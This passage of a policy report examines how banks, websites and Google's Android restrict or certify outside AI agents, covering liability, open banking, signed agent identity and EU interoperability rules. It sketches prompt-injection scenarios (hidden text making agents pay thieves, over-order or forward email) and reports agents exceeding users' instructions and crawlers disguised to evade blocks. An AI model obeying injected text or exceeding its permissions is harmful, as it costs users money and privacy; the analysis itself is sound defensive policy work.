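JPMorgan blocks agents that it detects using a customer's login details. According to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026), the bank still supports "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers", such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other companies' apps. Muse uses Plaid to read balances, transactions and investments, so a JPMorgan customer should still be able to ask Muse what she spent last month, but she cannot have it log in and pay a bill.

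The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks agents that log in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that AI models can instead connect through an MCP server on which Schwab controls the login. He added, "We do not allow them to move money" (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Schwab's trial of AI access for traders began with a single model, and the firm plans to add more, according to *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (EconoTimes, 2026).

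Other financial companies set different limits. The table also draws on *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

| Company | What outside agents can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read data through intermediaries | Log in or act on accounts |
| Citi | Read limited data through certain intermediaries | Log in or carry out transactions |
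| Schwab | Trade through connections Schwab controls | Log in as the client or move money |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Analyse portfolios and place trades the user approves | Make payments or withdrawals |
| Robinhood | Trade shares and make card purchases without approval each time | Not given |

Bank of America also limits agents, and says it will do so until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It wants a person to give approval before any money leaves an account.

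### Passwords, tokens and losses

An agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, including adding a new payee. The bank sees what looks like the customer's own login. One bank executive told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that banks struggle to tell agents apart or to know whether the customer authorised them.

An access token avoids much of this. The customer logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives the agent's maker a long code that works only for those accounts and the actions she has agreed to. The agent never sees her password. The code can expire, and she can cancel it without affecting anything else. Some tokens only let the agent read account information, while others also let it make payments.

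Regulation E, a federal rule, governs most disputes over money lost from personal accounts. The bank must refund an unauthorised transfer, minus a share that the customer bears. If someone steals her login and she reports it within two business days of finding out, her share is at most $50. If she takes longer, it is usually at most $500. She can lose more if she leaves a fraudulent transfer on her statement unreported for over 60 days. However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it access to her account, even if that person exceeded her instructions, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

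Regulation E is much older than AI agents, so applying it to them takes some interpretation:

| What the customer gave the agent | The agent pays the wrong person or too much | A criminal steals the login, token or data and takes money |
|---|---|---|
| Her password | The customer bears the loss | The bank, apart from her share |
| A read-only token | The agent cannot pay | The bank, apart from her share |
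| A token that allows payments | Probably the customer if the token allowed the payment, and the bank if it did not | The bank, apart from her share |

A transfer caused by prompt injection is hard to classify as authorized or unauthorized. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an agent send $2,000 to a thief. The customer could argue that the thief caused the transfer without her authority, and the bank could reply that she had given the agent access. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's assistant as the customer's own tool might help the bank. If another court applied that view to payments, it would treat the customer as having made the transfer herself, and she would bear the loss.

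Dimon has said that customers who authorise an agent must take responsibility for it, according to 东方财富网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese report on the restrictions. No federal law fully divides liability among the agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI developers should not receive immunity. Customers may still have to sue a developer to recover their money.

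These rules weaken the banks' argument about liability. A customer who gives an agent her password will often bear the cost of its mistakes. But the bank still has to investigate her claim, and it may be unable to prove that the agent, rather than a thief, made the payment.

Regulation E does not cover business accounts. If the office manager's agent pays a false invoice from the firm's account, the firm usually bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. The regulation also excludes most securities trades, so a customer whose agent buys the wrong shares has to rely on her contract with the broker and on securities law.

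### The dispute over data fees

The data sharing that JPMorgan still supports is no longer free for intermediaries. In July 2025, the bank told them it would start charging for customers' account data. Forbes reported that the proposed fees would cost Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three quarters of its 2024 revenue.

JPMorgan argued that the intermediaries were overloading its systems. According to an internal memo that CNBC reported that month, they made 1.89 billion requests in June 2025. Only 13% of these, about 246 million, came from customers making transactions. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) also gives the 13% figure. The other 1.6 billion requests may still have been useful, because a budgeting app has to collect new transactions in the background so that its user sees them when she opens it. Some apps probably check more often than anyone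 needs, and a limit on background requests would have dealt with that directly.

If June was a typical month and Plaid had made all the requests, $300 million a year would come to 1.3 cents per request. Plaid was only one of several intermediaries, so its effective price must have been higher. Like Meta's fee on WhatsApp, such a charge may drive out small companies even if large ones can afford it.

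Plaid agreed in September 2025 to pay JPMorgan an undisclosed price for access. By November, JPMorgan had similar contracts with intermediaries that accounted for over 95% of requests. CNBC reported that the bank had accepted lower fees than it first proposed and made concessions on how it would handle requests.

An agent maker that wants to read JPMorgan balances therefore depends on terms negotiated between JPMorgan and Plaid. Plaid can pass on the bank's fee or refuse the agent maker as a customer. JPMorgan does not pay this fee for its own app.

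### Section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic copies of their financial data. The Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for that person. Congress was thinking of people and companies, but the maker of an AI agent might argue that the definition covers the software too.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued detailed rules under section 1033 in October 2024. The rules would have required banks to share customers' data, free of charge, with companies those customers had authorised. Customers would have had to renew each authorisation at least once a year. Banks would also have had to offer a connection that did not use the customer's password. The rules did not require banks to let outside companies make payments, so they would not have forced JPMorgan to let Muse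 pay a bill.

Banks sued immediately over the CFPB's open-banking rules. In 2025 the CFPB decided to rewrite them, and that October a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing them in the meantime. Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026) reported that the administration was reviewing the new proposal in early August 2026. A few days later, PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving ahead with lifting the ban on fees. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees the CFPB allows. Until enforceable rules are in place, US banks and intermediaries will mostly settle access and prices by contract.

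### Public admission in the UK

In Britain, a public authority decides which companies may connect to bank accounts. In 2017, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build common connections for outside companies, and payment law required other banks to give access too.

A company that wants to connect goes through several steps:

1. It applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, with its business plan, security policy, insurance and details of its managers. A company that only reads data has to register. One that starts payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 in capital.
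2. If the FCA approves the company, it adds the company to a public register.
3. The company obtains a digital certificate that proves its identity to banks.
4. Each customer logs in at her own bank and approves the connection. The company receives a token rather than her password.

A bank cannot turn away an approved company just because it competes with the bank. It may refuse access if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent use, and it must then report the refusal to the FCA. If an unauthorised payment goes through an outside company, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if the company was at fault.

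Open banking had more than 15 million users by July 2025, according to Open Banking Limited, the body that runs its technical standards. This scale shows that banks can connect to many outside companies without sharing passwords. There is much less evidence on whether doing so reduces fraud. The trade association UK Finance reported that customers lost £450.7 million in 2024 to scams that tricked them into sending money, but this total covers all kinds of bank transfer, so it does not show whether open banking payments are safer.

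British customers can also authorise automatic payments by setting a maximum for each payment and for each month. The bank rejects any payment that would exceed either limit. The nine banks must offer this free for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts. For example, an approved company could move up to £500 a month from a customer's current account to their higher-interest savings account at another bank.

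The FCA designed its checks for companies, not AI models. Authorisation shows who runs an agent and who is accountable for it, but does not measure how well the agent resists hidden instructions. In the United States, the proposed AI AGENT Act would create a register of agents at the Federal Trade Commission.

### Why limits by action are easier to justify than a ban

Banks have a stronger case for blocking agents than shops do. A single login can expose a customer's savings, and transfers are harder to reverse than purchases. But banks have published little evidence of losses. Unnamed sources told Mills that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside accounts, and that some agents seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).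 Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking agents, said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

Schwab's figures suggest that the problem is still small. Wurster said the company might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week, and that few clients seemed interested in handing over their login details. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that an international group of banks has warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, but a warning does not show how often this happens. Hong also describes a crime campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped to steal more than 600,000 card records. The criminals were using those agents themselves, so banning customers' agents would not have stopped them.

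Banks also have a lot of money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would gain at least $320 a year. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu reports an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The economist also warned that such agents could erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund lending. That is a serious concern for regulators, who have privately welcomed the restrictions, but it is about the stability of banks, not the safety of customers' accounts.

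The ban on sharing passwords is easy to justify even without loss figures, because a token lets an agent read the same data with much less risk. The customer therefore loses little if the bank offers tokens on reasonable terms. A bank that blocked passwords and also made tokens unaffordable would in effect ban agents entirely.

A ban on all payments is harder to justify, except as a temporary measure while banks build more selective controls. A bank could require the customer to approve each new payee in its own app, cap what an agent can spend and delay unusually large transfers. Schwab's approach shows that banks can treat some actions differently from others. Its line between trading and moving money is imperfect, though, because a misled agent can lose a client's savings through bad trades without withdrawing any money.

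Transfers between a customer's own accounts would be a good test of a bank's motives for restricting agents. If the customer has already verified her savings account at another bank, an agent that moves money there is less likely to send it to a thief than one that pays strangers' invoices. A bank that let agents pay bills but not make these transfers would have trouble justifying the difference on safety grounds.

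## Signed identity for agents on the web

A bank can give an agent maker a token because the customer logs in at the bank to approve the connection. Most websites have no such arrangement with the agents that visit them. When the office manager's agent asks a toner shop for a page, the shop sees a network address and a few lines of text describing the software. A competitor copying the shop's prices or a fraudster testing stolen cards can send much the same information.

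### Why the usual checks fail

The systems that accidentally block some shopping agents look for signs that a visitor is human. Gradient, which invests in companies that build browser agents, lists puzzles that require eyesight, scores for mouse movement and typing rhythm, limits based on how fast people click, and alarms when a customer seems to log in from two distant places at once. A fraudster who types by hand may pass all of these checks.

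Websites also lack a reliable way to tell which company runs an agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why. Any program can copy another's user-agent string, and an honest agent may present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. Network addresses are harder to fake, but agent makers often rent them from cloud companies, and a dedicated block is expensive and slow to set up. An agent maker could agree on secret passwords with a few chosen sites, but not with every site.

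Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, says that more than half of the traffic reaching those sites is now automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part (*The Internet has a second audience*, 2026). The automated share also includes search engines and scrapers, so it does not measure how many people shop through agents.

### How Web Bot Auth works

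Web Bot Auth lets a provider prove that a request comes from its agent. The provider signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

1. The provider publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site and the address of the provider's directory, along with the time of signing and an expiry time.
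3. The shop, or a security firm that screens its traffic, fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The shop applies its own policy to that provider. It can admit the agent, limit its requests, let it search but not buy, or block it.

Sometimes the shop cannot check the agent's signature, for example because the provider's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this differently from a bad signature, since an outage is not evidence that the agent is dishonest.

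The minimum signature names the shop but not the page or the contents of the order, so a thief who obtained a signed request could attach its signature to a different order at the same shop until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Encryption makes such a theft difficult, and the agent can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the order. A shop could reasonably require these extra details for purchases and accept the minimum signature for browsing.

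A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign anything. The provider can remove the matching public key from its directory, but it can't alert sites that have kept a copy. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for 24 hours, so the thief could continue to impersonate the agent for up to a day after the provider removes the key.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the provider's private key signed the request. It does not show whether the provider is honest, the agent behaves well or the user agreed to the request. Suppose hidden text in a product review makes the manager's agent order forty toner cartridges instead of one. The agent still signs the order, and the shop finds the signature valid.

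A Web Bot Auth signature identifies an agent but doesn't show what it intends to do. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, compares the signature to a passport and overstates the case when it says that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents.

A provider can also abandon its directory and open another under a new address, and the protocol does not try to prevent this. Signatures are therefore not much use for a blocklist, because a blocked provider can soon return under another name. They suit an allowlist better, since a provider with a good record would lose that record by changing its address.

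Most web requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that this alone is not evidence against the sender. At least one security vendor, Edge Network, disagrees. The sample code it offers website owners blocks unsigned visitors that look automated and describes them as "automation that refused to identify itself". If many sites use code like this, agent makers will have little choice but to sign.

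### Cloudflare's list of verified bots

Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and later added a category of "signed agents". Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that these agents take instructions from many individual users, whereas a search crawler works for one company. Cloudflare now includes both kinds of bot in its verified bots programme. It labels a bot "Direct" if one operator controls it and "Intermediary" if many users do, as with Meta's Muse.

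Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for entry. The operator must identify the bot reliably, through Web Bot Auth or an older method such as a published list of network addresses. The bot must also behave well, which means obeying robots.txt, keeping its request rate reasonable and not evading site owners' wishes. Neither condition tests how well an agent resists prompt injection.

The rule on behaviour favours site owners in disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity. An agent maker could lose its verified status on every site that uses Cloudflare's list if its agent acts for a customer on a site whose owner has told it to stay away. In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list and accused it of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for its own. This dispute could have been easier to settle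 if Perplexity and Browserbase had signed all their requests.

Operators apply through an online form, and Cloudflare shows rejected applicants the reason in its dashboard. Cloudflare can remove a bot if its traffic does not match its stated purpose, if it has unpatched security flaws or if an attacker takes over its network addresses. After repeated violations, it can remove all the bots an organisation runs. This discourages a company from running an abusive crawler alongside a well-behaved agent, but the agent's users may lose access because of the crawler. Cloudflare's published rules include no way to appeal a removal, which Zhang and Xu would require a certifier to offer.

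The list matters most on sites whose owners never change their settings. Cloudflare's default settings have traditionally exempted verified bots from blocking. Customers on every plan can now set separate policies for AI crawlers and agents, but many small site owners will probably leave the decision to Cloudflare.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in this traffic. It sells site owners tools to charge bots for access, and in August 2026 it announced a wallet that will give agents a verifiable identity and a way to pay (Cloudflare (2026)). There is no evidence that it favours agents that use its wallet, but a rival wallet maker would have good reason to want detailed admission rules and a way to appeal to an outside body.

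### Blocking one user behind a shared agent

A signature from Muse does not identify the user behind a request. If one user tests stolen cards through Muse, a shop can either block Muse and lose the honest customers who use it, or allow Muse and accept the fraud. In November 2026, Cloudflare promoted more selective controls. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), sites can see which agents visit, block some of them only on pages with advertising, and use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single account.

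Cloudflare creates this identifier by hashing a username into a random-looking string of characters. The string stays the same for a given domain but differs between domains, so the toner shop and a bookshop cannot match their records by comparing strings. If the toner shop sees forty failed card payments under one string, it can block that account without affecting other Muse users. Because the string depends on a username, it probably does not help against agents that browse without signing in.

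This selective blocking reduces privacy because the identifier, though a pseudonym, lets the shop and Cloudflare link everything an agent does through one account. The shop learns little new about the customer's identity, since she has already signed in. Cloudflare may learn more, because it processes usernames for many sites and could in principle link accounts that the sites cannot. Many usernames are email addresses, so someone who obtained the identifiers and knew how Cloudflare made them could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret to the calculation would prevent this as long as the secret did not leak. Cloudflare says the identifiers do not compromise users' privacy, but users have to trust it not to link their accounts.

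Cloudflare is also experimenting with sending websites information about an agent's user in a standard header that can carry a visitor's network address. Sharing that address would reveal more than the hashed identifier does, because sites could compare it with each other and use it to estimate the user's location.

Small shops may not benefit from the identifiers, because Cloudflare introduced them in an early-access programme for enterprise customers of its bot management service. A shop without access would still have to admit or block the agent as a whole.

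The option to block agents on pages with advertising protects revenue more than safety. Publishers have a reasonable complaint, because an agent can read an article without anyone seeing the ads. But blocking a user's agent from a page the user could open in person fits poorly with Cloudflare's own "Intermediation Principle", which holds that an agent should not change the business relationship between a user and a site.

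Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. It has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies. Rijo points out that the members are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether small agent makers or privacy groups have a say.

### Payment schemes and the agent-to-business standard

A shop that accepts payments from agents needs to know more than who runs each agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and announced in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. In its signed message, the agent also indicates whether it is browsing or paying, and it can include details that help the shop recognise a returning customer and take payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens instead of card numbers.

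Visa and Mastercard can withdraw an agent's approval, which gives its maker a reason to prevent fraud. They also profit when agents pay by card. An agent that pays by bank transfer would gain much less from their approval, even if it were just as safe.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, addresses the user's consent more directly. The user signs a digital mandate that approves a specific basket or sets limits on what the agent may buy. If an office manager's mandate covers toner for under 80 dollars, the payment company can refuse an order for forty cartridges even if the agent's signature is valid.

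Meta and Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents, are developing a broader open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists the other participants as Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Meta wants more shops to admit Muse, while Walmart and merchants on Shopify could win sales that Amazon turns away. Those interests favour admitting agents in general, though the eight companies could write requirements that suit their own products.

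| Scheme | What it tells the business | Who governs it | Whether a small or self-hosted agent can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which provider's key signed the request | An open working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force | Yes, with a key and a web address, but each site decides whether to admit it |
| Cloudflare's verified bots | That Cloudflare has approved the bot's identification and behaviour | Cloudflare | It can apply |
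| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Whether an approved agent is browsing or paying, and for which customer | Visa | Only if Visa approves it |
| The Meta and Sierra standard | Not given | The eight companies developing it | Not given |

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) doubts that one protocol will win. AI companies have reportedly started working together on common protocols to avoid fragmentation (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). In the meantime, a small shop will probably rely on its payment company or security firm to support several standards, which gives those firms more influence over which agents can access the shop's site.

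### The dispute over who admits agents

Supporters of signed identity argue that it lets websites distinguish between bots instead of blocking them all. Browserbase says that useful agents currently run into defences built to stop abuse. A shop that could easily verify agents and set limits for each one would also find it harder to defend a complete ban as proportionate. But an agent's maker benefits from signing only if sites treat identified agents better than disguised ones.

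Critics worry that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* describes Cloudflare's programme as centralised and curated, providing quality control for paying customers but gatekeeping for the rest of the web. It also criticises Cloudflare for requiring a minimum volume of traffic and delisting inactive agents, rules that would be hardest on new and small agents. Cloudflare's current published conditions mention neither rule.

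The protocol does not require Cloudflare. Any site can check signatures itself, and Akamai and Amazon's cloud division also verify them for their customers. But a small shop learns very little from an unknown provider's valid signature, and few shop owners have time to research hundreds of providers. They will tend to use their security firm's list, just as many employers keep the tool registry that comes with their software. The critics are right about the lists, even though the protocol is open. Site owners would have more control if they could easily switch between lists from different companies or combine them.

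Signing is also difficult for self-hosted agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on its owner's computer. The copies cannot safely share one private key, because anyone could extract it from their own copy and sign requests as OpenClaw. If each owner used a separate key and web address, every site would see the same unique identifier and could track that person. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people for this reason. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, shares OpenAI's signature with millions of others. OpenClaw users could send their requests through a cloud browser that signs for them, but they would then depend on another company, and many of them chose a self-hosted agent to avoid that.

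### Progress at the IETF and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit its authentication standard for final review by the end of April 2026. The group missed that date. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, published the first working-group version of their draft on 1 September 2026, and its details may still change.

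Some of the delay came from disagreement about what the standard was for. At a November 2025 meeting, three participants objected to the early documents and asked the group to define use cases first (IETF (2025)). One of them, Brian Campbell, suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding approach, in which both computers present certificates when they connect. Meunier and Major prefer to put the signature in the request itself so that it can pass through intermediaries such as Cloudflare.

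At the same meeting, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone could copy a provider's public key into their own directory. The copier could not sign new requests without the private key, but a careless site might attribute the provider's traffic to the copier. The current draft therefore requires sites to check the key and the directory's address together.

In July 2026, the group gave equal time to the signature draft and to a proposal for anonymous bot authentication (IETF (2026)). Anonymous authentication could help self-hosted agents if it let them show they met a site's conditions without revealing their owners. It would be less useful to a shop that wants a named company to take responsibility for a disputed order.

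Companies have begun using Web Bot Auth before the standard is final. Edge Network describes adoption as "early and uneven" and notes that Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from its main search crawler. There appear to be no public figures for the share of agent traffic that is signed, or for how often websites wrongly block agents. Cloudflare could probably measure the signed share from its own traffic. Researchers could test whether signing reduces wrongful blocking by sending the same agent to a sample of websites with and without a signature and comparing how often it gets through.

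## Google's certification of rival assistants on Android

On a phone, the operating system controls what an AI agent can hear, read and do. Google makes both Android, which about 60% of European mobile users have, and the Gemini assistant. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini. But Google may require certification first for five sensitive features, so it will help decide which competitors can use them.

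### The four kinds of access

Suppose an office manager is carrying boxes and asks a rival assistant on her Android phone to reorder the toner cartridge she bought last time. The assistant has to hear her while the screen is off, which the Commission calls invocation. It needs context, such as the old order in her email, to identify the cartridge. It then has to act by opening the shop's app and placing the order. It also needs computing resources, including permission to keep running after she puts the phone away. If the assistant lacks any of these, she has to finish the order herself or ask Gemini.

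The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides the four kinds of access into 11 features.

| Kind of access | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own wake word at any time | No |
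| Context | Centralised app data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration with apps | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
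| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a background window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Use Google's built-in AI models, including Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Its own models on the phone | Install and run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
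| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Before the decision, Google kept most of the first three kinds of access for its own services. Assistants that users installed themselves could not act across other apps or respond to a wake word the way Google's assistant responds to "Hey Google". Google had already opened its built-in models to other developers, but did not guarantee that they would run as well for rivals as for Gemini.

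Structured integration needs the app developer's cooperation. For example, a toner shop could offer assistants a "reorder" function and decide what it does. With screen automation, the assistant opens the shop's app in a hidden window and presses the buttons itself. The Commission mentions the user's consent to this but not the shop's, so shops that object to outside agents may end up in disputes with assistant makers, as Amazon has with Perplexity.

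Rival assistants are already popular on Android. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, put the daily users of ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services in the tens of millions. Android runs each of these apps in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data, so it cannot handle the toner order from start to finish. Phone makers can give deeper access to partners they have vetted, but a small firm would have to persuade each phone maker separately.

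### What Google has to do

The order applies Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give outside developers free and effective access to the operating system features its own services use. Unlike in its interim order against Meta over WhatsApp, the Commission did not have to prove dominance or urgent harm. The Brussels economic think tank Bruegel (2026) supports setting such duties in advance because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce remedies.

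The Commission used a specification proceeding, which sets out how a gatekeeper must comply without deciding whether it has broken the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the resulting decision is binding but carries no fine. Under the DMA, a company that ignores the decision risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

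Google must provide the features free of charge on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers. Rival assistants' access must work as well as Gemini's, without extra steps for the user, and Google cannot limit it to the phone's default assistant. Most features are due with Android 18, by 1 August 2027. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

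When Gemini gains a new function within one of the 11 features, Google must offer it to rivals at the same time. This should prevent Google from keeping rivals permanently one version behind. But Google could delay new Gemini functions in Europe so that it has nothing to share, much as Apple has held back some iPhone features there because of the DMA.

### The certification rules

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on the Commission's 32 pages of measures, describes the conditions that Google may set for the five restricted features. They fall into three groups:

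- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously.
- It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which would include prompt injection.
- Its developer must keep up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities and have procedures for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

Google must turn these into detailed criteria that are transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. It must not add commercial requirements, such as a share of the developer's revenue. Services other than AI assistants can request the same features through a separate process.

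An applicant can seek certification from Google or from an outside body called a trusted certification authority. Google approves these authorities, can revoke any certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Whoever assesses the application must finish within four weeks of receiving it.

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause users severe and immediate harm.

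According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, users must also be able to grant the restricted features to an app that has not passed. A refusal would then be less damaging than a rejection from Apple's App Store, since users could still choose the assistant and give it full access. How many would do so depends on what warnings they see and how many settings they have to change.

### One assistant's application

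Suppose the small firm that built the office manager's shopping agent wants it to reorder toner through any shop's app. The agent needs screen automation, as well as centralised app data to find old orders.

Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, consult outside companies and the Commission, and then publish the final terms and start accepting applications by 1 May. Google still writes the terms, and its choices in drafting them may matter more than any later decision about a single applicant.

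The firm applies that day. The certifier must first decide whether a program that only shops has "advanced reasoning capabilities". If the program lacks them, the firm may have to use the separate process for other services. The reasoning requirement has no obvious link to safety, because a simple program that can only repeat an old order is easier to secure than one that plans for itself. The requirement may be meant to stop ordinary apps from calling themselves assistants to get users' data, but limiting what each app can do with the data would address that more directly.

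As certifier, Google has to decide what "adequately hardened" means. In Anthropic's September tests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Anthropic's own model and 9.2% of the time against the best rival. A 5% limit would admit only Anthropic's model, while a 10% limit would admit both, and Google could defend either limit as adequate. It could also choose attacks that Gemini already handles well. The easiest safeguard would be to put Gemini through the same test and publish its score.

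If the four weeks start on 1 May, the firm gets its answer by 29 May. The deadline is less useful if the certifier can repeatedly return the application as incomplete before the four weeks begin. Suppose the certifier refuses the assistant because it follows instructions hidden in a shop's product reviews. If the firm fixes the fault in two weeks and the new application takes another four, the second answer arrives on 10 July, before the features have to be available. A third attempt on the same schedule would end on 21 August, after certified rivals could have launched.

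An outside certifier might be quicker or more sympathetic, but it depends on Google's approval to stay in business. It will presumably also charge a fee, even though Google itself may not charge for access. A fee of, say, €50,000 would matter little to OpenAI but could deter this firm.

Updates are harder to handle fairly. The firm may rent its model from a company that releases a new one every few months. A full assessment after every change could leave the assistant always a month out of date, but without any reassessment, the firm could pass with a strong model and then switch to a cheaper one that is easier to trick. Certifiers could repeat the automated attack tests for each new model and save full reviews for larger changes, such as a new tool. Google would gain an unfair advantage if Gemini could skip the tests that delay its rivals' updates.

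Suppose the firm passes, and in October a researcher shows that a carefully worded message can make the assistant forward private email. Google might suspend the assistant. That could be right if criminals are already using the trick, since the attack could reach every user within hours. But no leading model resists every attack, so Google could probably find a similar demonstration against any rival it wanted to suspend, or against Gemini. It is also unclear whether a security flaw counts as a "practice" of the assistant, or whether the rule covers only deliberate misconduct. *Keeping the Gate* criticises the lack of a standard of proof and points out that Google's automated abuse detection has a record of false alarms.

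The firm can appeal, but Google appointed the body that hears the appeal. A large company could wait for the outcome and complain to the Commission or a court in the meantime, but a small one might lose most of its customers before the appeal is decided, because users can easily replace an assistant that stops working for a month with the one already on their phone.

### The integrity exception and the 2025 Apple decision

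Google's power to require certification rests on an exception in Article 6(7), which lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system. The gatekeeper must justify these measures. Integrity roughly means that the system keeps working as designed, without unauthorised changes.

The Commission had earlier read this exception narrowly. On 19 March 2025, it told Apple how to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. According to *Keeping the Gate*, that decision rejected any arrangement that let the gatekeeper choose who benefits. It also held that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had chosen integrity as the only one. Apple could not use distrust of a company as a reason to refuse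 it access, because outsiders cannot verify a judgement about trust.

The July decision is hard to reconcile with this. The Commission now accepts conditions on "privacy, security and integrity", and the condition about the developer's procedures comes close to a test of whether Google trusts the company. *Keeping the Gate* calls this a blatant contradiction, but suggests it may arise because the Commission considers agents a different kind of risk from connected devices.

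There are good reasons for that view. A watch only displays the messages it receives, whereas an assistant may treat a message as an instruction. If the assistant can also read and operate the user's other apps, the message's author may be able to use the user's permissions to move money or change the phone's settings. The people who wrote the DMA's exception in the early 2020s probably did not consider that a trustworthy company's product could follow instructions from strangers.

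The argument fits some of the five features better than others. System integration and screen automation let a misled assistant change how the phone and its apps behave, so they threaten integrity in a fairly ordinary sense. The main danger of centralised app data is a leak, which the Apple decision would have treated as a privacy issue. Certification may still be sensible for that feature, but the Commission would need to explain why the exception covers it.

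The April draft followed the Apple decision more closely than the final decision did. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes equal access for all apps without certification. The table compares the draft with the final decision, using the commentary's count of features for the draft.

| | Draft of 27 April 2026 | Decision of 16 July 2026 |
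|---|---|---|
| Features | 13 | 11 |
| Who can use the most sensitive ones | All apps, with the user's consent | Certified assistants, plus apps that users exempt |
| Main deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Google's reports on its progress | Public versions of all of them | Public versions of the final reports on features, and of others if the Commission asks |

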